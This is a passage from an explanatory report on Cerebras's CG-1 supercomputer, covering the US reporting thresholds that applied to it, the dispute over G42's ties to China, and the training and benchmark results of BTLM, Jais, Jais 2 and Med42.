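CG-1 was also too small to fall under the reporting rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which set an initial threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. Even CG-1's advertised peak is a twenty-fifth of that. The order also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take CG-1 more than six years at its dense peak and far longer at the speeds it reaches in practice. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

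### The dispute over G42's links to China

American officials worried more about G42's ties to China than about the Emirates. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. Officials feared that American technology, and genetic data from G42's healthcare business, could reach the Chinese government. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 and related companies.

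G42 rejected the allegations, but it also reduced its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was removing Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, under an agreement with security commitments that the American and Emirati governments helped shape.

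At the launch, Cerebras said it would operate CG-1 under US law and so keep the technology away from hostile states. This is a good answer to the fear that someone might divert the chips, because the hardware is in the United States and an American company controls access and can cut off a user.

Control by the operator does less to address fears about what users do with the machine. An operator can check who submits a job and stop one that looks suspicious, but it can't control a model once the customer has downloaded it. There was little left to protect in the best-known models trained on CG-1, because their developers published the weights for anyone to download, including users in China.

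## Which models were trained on it

Cerebras and its partners trained the language models BTLM and the first Jais on CG-1 in 2023, and later did at least part of the work on Jais 2 there. M42, a healthcare company in Abu Dhabi, used the machine to adapt a Meta model to medicine. Cerebras also credits the wider Condor Galaxy network with other models, some of which have only an indirect link to CG-1.

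### What "trained on CG-1" can mean

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, which starts from random weights and trains the model to predict hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with far less text, for example to make it follow instructions. Companies call both training, though pretraining usually takes far more computing.

CG-1 can run several jobs at once, so a model described as trained on a "4-exaflop supercomputer" may have used only a quarter of it. Once CG-2 was running, the name "Condor Galaxy" no longer identified a single machine. A model's own paper is usually the best evidence of which systems it used, because press releases tend to name the whole network.

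For four models, a paper or an official statement names CG-1:

| Model | Work done | Machine | CS-2s used |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTLM, July 2023 | Pretraining | CG-1 | Varied, at most 32 |
| Jais, August 2023 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | CG-1 | 16 in the final runs |
| Med42, October 2023 | Fine-tuning of Llama 2 | CG-1 | Unclear |
| Jais 2, paper of August 2026 | Pretraining and most of the fine-tuning | CG-1 and CG-2 | Up to 64 |

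### BTLM

In May 2023 the Opentensor Foundation commissioned Cerebras to build BTLM, the Bittensor Language Model, a small model that could handle long texts. It was meant for use on Bittensor, a blockchain-based network for sharing AI models. Cerebras released BTLM on 24 July, four days after announcing CG-1. Dey and colleagues wrote at the release that two G42 companies had provided the computing time.

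Dey and colleagues describe CG-1 as a cluster of 64 CS-2s, but only 32 were running when they finished the model. They don't give a training time, but CG-1 began operating in June, so the run took less than eight weeks. It needed about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which would take 32 systems two and a half to five days at the 1 to 1.9 petaflops per CS-2 seen in other work. The actual run probably took longer, because the team had to make room for more urgent jobs.

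In the full name, BTLM-3B-8K, "3B" is the model's 2.6 billion parameters rounded up, and "8K" is its context length of 8,192 tokens, the amount of text it can process at once. The team trained it on SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens of mainly English text. They had made SlimPajama by removing duplicates and very short documents from a public collection about twice the size.

To save computing, the developers used sequences of 2,048 tokens for the first three-quarters of the data and 8,192 for the rest. In a trial, a much smaller model trained this way handled long text about as well as one trained on long sequences throughout, and its training took 26% fewer operations.

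BTLM was trained on about 236 tokens per parameter, although about 20 would have made the best use of the computing. The extra training gives a better small model, which takes little computing to run. With its weights compressed to 4 bits each, BTLM needs 3 gigabytes of memory and fits on a phone.

The paper's title promises "7B Parameter Performance in a 3B Parameter Model". The main evidence is a comparison with three models of BTLM's size and ten with about 7 billion parameters. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

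| Model | Common sense | World knowledge | Reading | MMLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTLM, 2.6 billion parameters | 59.9 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-Alpha v2, 2.7 billion | 58.0 | 31.7 | 48.1 | 26.6 | 9.7 |
| RedPajama-INCITE, 6.7 billion | 59.5 | 40.1 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-2, 6.6 billion | 63.4 | 47.5 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 13.7 |

BTLM beat all three models of its own size in every area. The claim in the paper's title holds only against the weaker half of the ten larger models. The other five, including both of Meta's LLaMA models, beat BTLM in all five areas, and all ten beat it on world knowledge. Dey and colleagues suggest this is because a small model has less room in its weights to store facts. BTLM's wins on MMLU, a four-choice exam, mean little because guessing would score 25%.

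The claim is stronger for long texts. BTLM beat two 7-billion-parameter models with the same context length on five of six measures of summary quality. However, in a test of finding the first topic in a long conversation, one of those models handled slightly longer conversations than BTLM.

Most of this quality came from the training method, which would also work on GPUs. In a workshop version of the paper, Dey and colleagues reduced the prediction error of a small test model by 12.7%. More training text reduced the error by 7.7%, better-tuned settings by 2.8% and changes to the model's design by 2.7%. They believed removing duplicates from the data also helped, but didn't measure the effect.

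In workshop slides from May 2024, Cerebras (2024) said BTLM was the best open 3-billion-parameter model until Stable LM 3B came out. BTLM was still popular, with more than a million downloads. In a press release two months earlier, which TechPowerUp reprinted, Cerebras had called it "the number one leading 3B model", possibly referring to downloads.

### The first Jais

The G42 company Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras released Jais in August 2023. *Jais and Jais-chat* reports that all the training and tuning experiments ran on CG-1, so the team's trial models were trained there too. One of them had 30 billion parameters and was trained only on Arabic; it was separate from the Jais 30B that followed later that year. The final runs used 16 CS-2s, half of those then installed and a quarter of the number in the finished machine.

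Jais has 13 billion parameters, so by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it needed about 260 billion tokens of training text. Its developers had only 55 billion tokens of Arabic, and reached 72 billion by translating English Wikipedia articles and books with their own software. They then repeated some of the Arabic to reach 116 billion tokens, and added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code. Arabic made up 29% of the total.

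In trials, English text helped only the larger models learn Arabic. It made models with 590 million and 1.3 billion parameters worse at predicting Arabic but improved those with 6.7 and 13 billion. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat the 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. The developers concluded that larger models are better at transferring what they learn from one language to the other.

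According to Cerebras, mixed-language models in its trials needed about 3.7 times as much computing as Arabic-only models to predict Arabic equally well. The mix still made sense for Jais because the team was shorter of Arabic text than of computing time.

Jais-chat, the version tuned to follow instructions, averaged 48.4% on Arabic tests of knowledge, common sense, misinformation and bias. Random guessing would score 33.6%. The best earlier model in the comparison, BLOOMz with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 42.9%, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 38.1%. Size explains only part of the lead over BLOOMz, because a version of Jais-chat with 6.7 billion parameters scored 46.4%. In English, the full Jais-chat scored 57.3%, almost level with Llama 2's 57.7%, after training on far less English.

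The Arabic comparison may have favoured Jais because the team translated most of the tests from English with the same software that had produced part of the training text. But native speakers translated the large MMLU exam by hand, and two smaller tests were originally in Arabic.

The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade answers to 80 open-ended questions in Arabic. Jais-chat scored about 400 points lower than ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, out of a possible 4,000. It came close to them in writing but did much worse in mathematics and programming. Jais was a leading open Arabic model in 2023, but it did not match the best commercial chatbots of that year.

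### Jais 2

The same three organisations made Jais 2, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained both from scratch, using 624 billion tokens of Arabic and about 1.6 trillion of other material, mainly English web text, mathematics and code. *Jais 2* reports that they collected almost nine times as much Arabic as before by loosening filters that had rejected whole documents over small amounts of noise and by adding new collections, including 26 billion tokens of religious text. Dialects are still rare in the Arabic data. The curated dialect collection covers 17 varieties but has only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic total.

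The proportions are close to those of the first Jais. Arabic makes up 28% of the main training mix, and the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 31 tokens per parameter, compared with 30 for its predecessor. The biggest change is in mathematics, which now makes up 20% of the mix. The team tested dozens of mixes on small models, and the best two contained only 20% and 8% Arabic. It raised the Arabic share to use all the Arabic text it had.

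For the last tenth of training, the team doubled the share of mathematics to 40% and cut Arabic to 20%. *Jais 2* reports gains of 5 to 9% from this stage, but a trial on a 2.7-billion-parameter model shows much less benefit from the new mix. In that trial, the average Arabic score was 42.66% with the new mix and 42.52% with the original, while the mathematics score was lower with the new mix, at 2.35% compared with 3.36%. The larger gains may have been measured by comparing models before and after the last stage, which would include the benefit of longer training.

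The paper credits CG-1 and CG-2 together without assigning any run to either, so CG-1's share of this work is unclear. No final run needed more than 64 CS-2s, so the team could have trained the 70-billion-parameter model entirely on either machine and used the other for the smaller model and the trials.

The last stage of tuning ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model generates several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The team doesn't explain the switch to GPUs, but weight streaming is poorly suited to generating text because the CS-2s would have to receive all the weights again for every new token.

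The team reports leading results among the open models it tested on two Arabic benchmarks, but does not claim to outperform closed commercial models. The benchmarks are the second version of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which uses multiple-choice questions, and AraGen, which tests written answers. The team also reports strong results in translation, summarisation, poetry, religion, cooking and dream interpretation. The paper describes general-purpose models such as Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 as only partly proficient in Arabic, and names AceGPT, ALLaM and Fanar among earlier Arabic-centred models.

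None of the developers is a neutral judge of either generation of Jais, because Inception's parent G42 and the university have both been major customers of Cerebras. Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, is also an author of the first Jais paper. But the developers published the weights of both generations, so outsiders can test the models.

### Med42 and the less certain cases

M42's *Med42* describes a 70-billion-parameter medical model built from Llama 2. Meta had already pretrained Llama 2, so CG-1 was used to adapt it to medical questions. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *M42 launches Med42 generative AI model to transform Abu Dhabi healthcare sector* names CG-1 and specifies full-parameter fine-tuning, which means the team adjusted all the weights rather than a small added set.

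The statement also attributes the speed of the work to the memory and cores of 64 CS-2s. M42 unveiled the model in October 2023, before the companies announced that CG-1 was complete, so the team may have had only half of them. The title of an October 2023 blog post listed by Cerebras (2024) says the work took a week, but Cerebras's March 2024 press release in TechPowerUp says it took a weekend. The shorter time may cover only the final run.

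Med42 scored 72% on sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, and M42 said this beat GPT-3.5 and Google's MedPaLM. M42 built the next version on Llama 3, and the evidence linking the first version to CG-1 doesn't cover the later one.

The same press release credits Condor Galaxy with Jais 30B and CrystalCoder, a model for language and programming from the LLM360 project, but doesn't say which machine trained them. The first version of Jais 30B was probably trained on CG-1, because the November 2023 release reprinted by Industry Today already presents the model as an achievement of the partnership, when work on CG-2 was just beginning. A later version, which had finished training on 1.3 trillion tokens by May 2024, could have been trained on either machine.

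The evidence that CrystalCoder was trained on CG-1 is less direct. *Crystal* (2024), the paper on the model, cites Cerebras's announcement of CG-1. The citation is consistent with training on CG-1 but doesn't show how much of the training took place there.

CG-1 almost certainly also helped adapt Llama models to Arabic. *Bilingual Adaptation of Monolingual Foundation Models* (2024) says the training ran on two Condor Galaxy supercomputers with 64 CS-2s each. Only CG-1 and CG-2 fit that description, because CG-3 uses the newer CS-3s. As with Med42, this work started from models Meta had already pretrained.

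One report of an early training run on CG-1 probably comes from a misunderstanding. ETCentric's *Cerebras, G42 Partner on a Supercomputer for Generative AI* said that the machine had finished its first run, a language model for G42, in ten days, but VentureBeat's *Cerebras unveils world's largest AI training supercomputer with 54M cores* gave ten days as the time it took to set up the machine.

### Models from the other Cerebras machines

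Cerebras trained the *Cerebras-GPT* models on Andromeda before CG-1 began operating, but they are easy to confuse with CG-1's models because BTLM builds on their design. The models in *Beyond Random Sampling* were trained on CG-2, the only machine the paper names in its hardware description.
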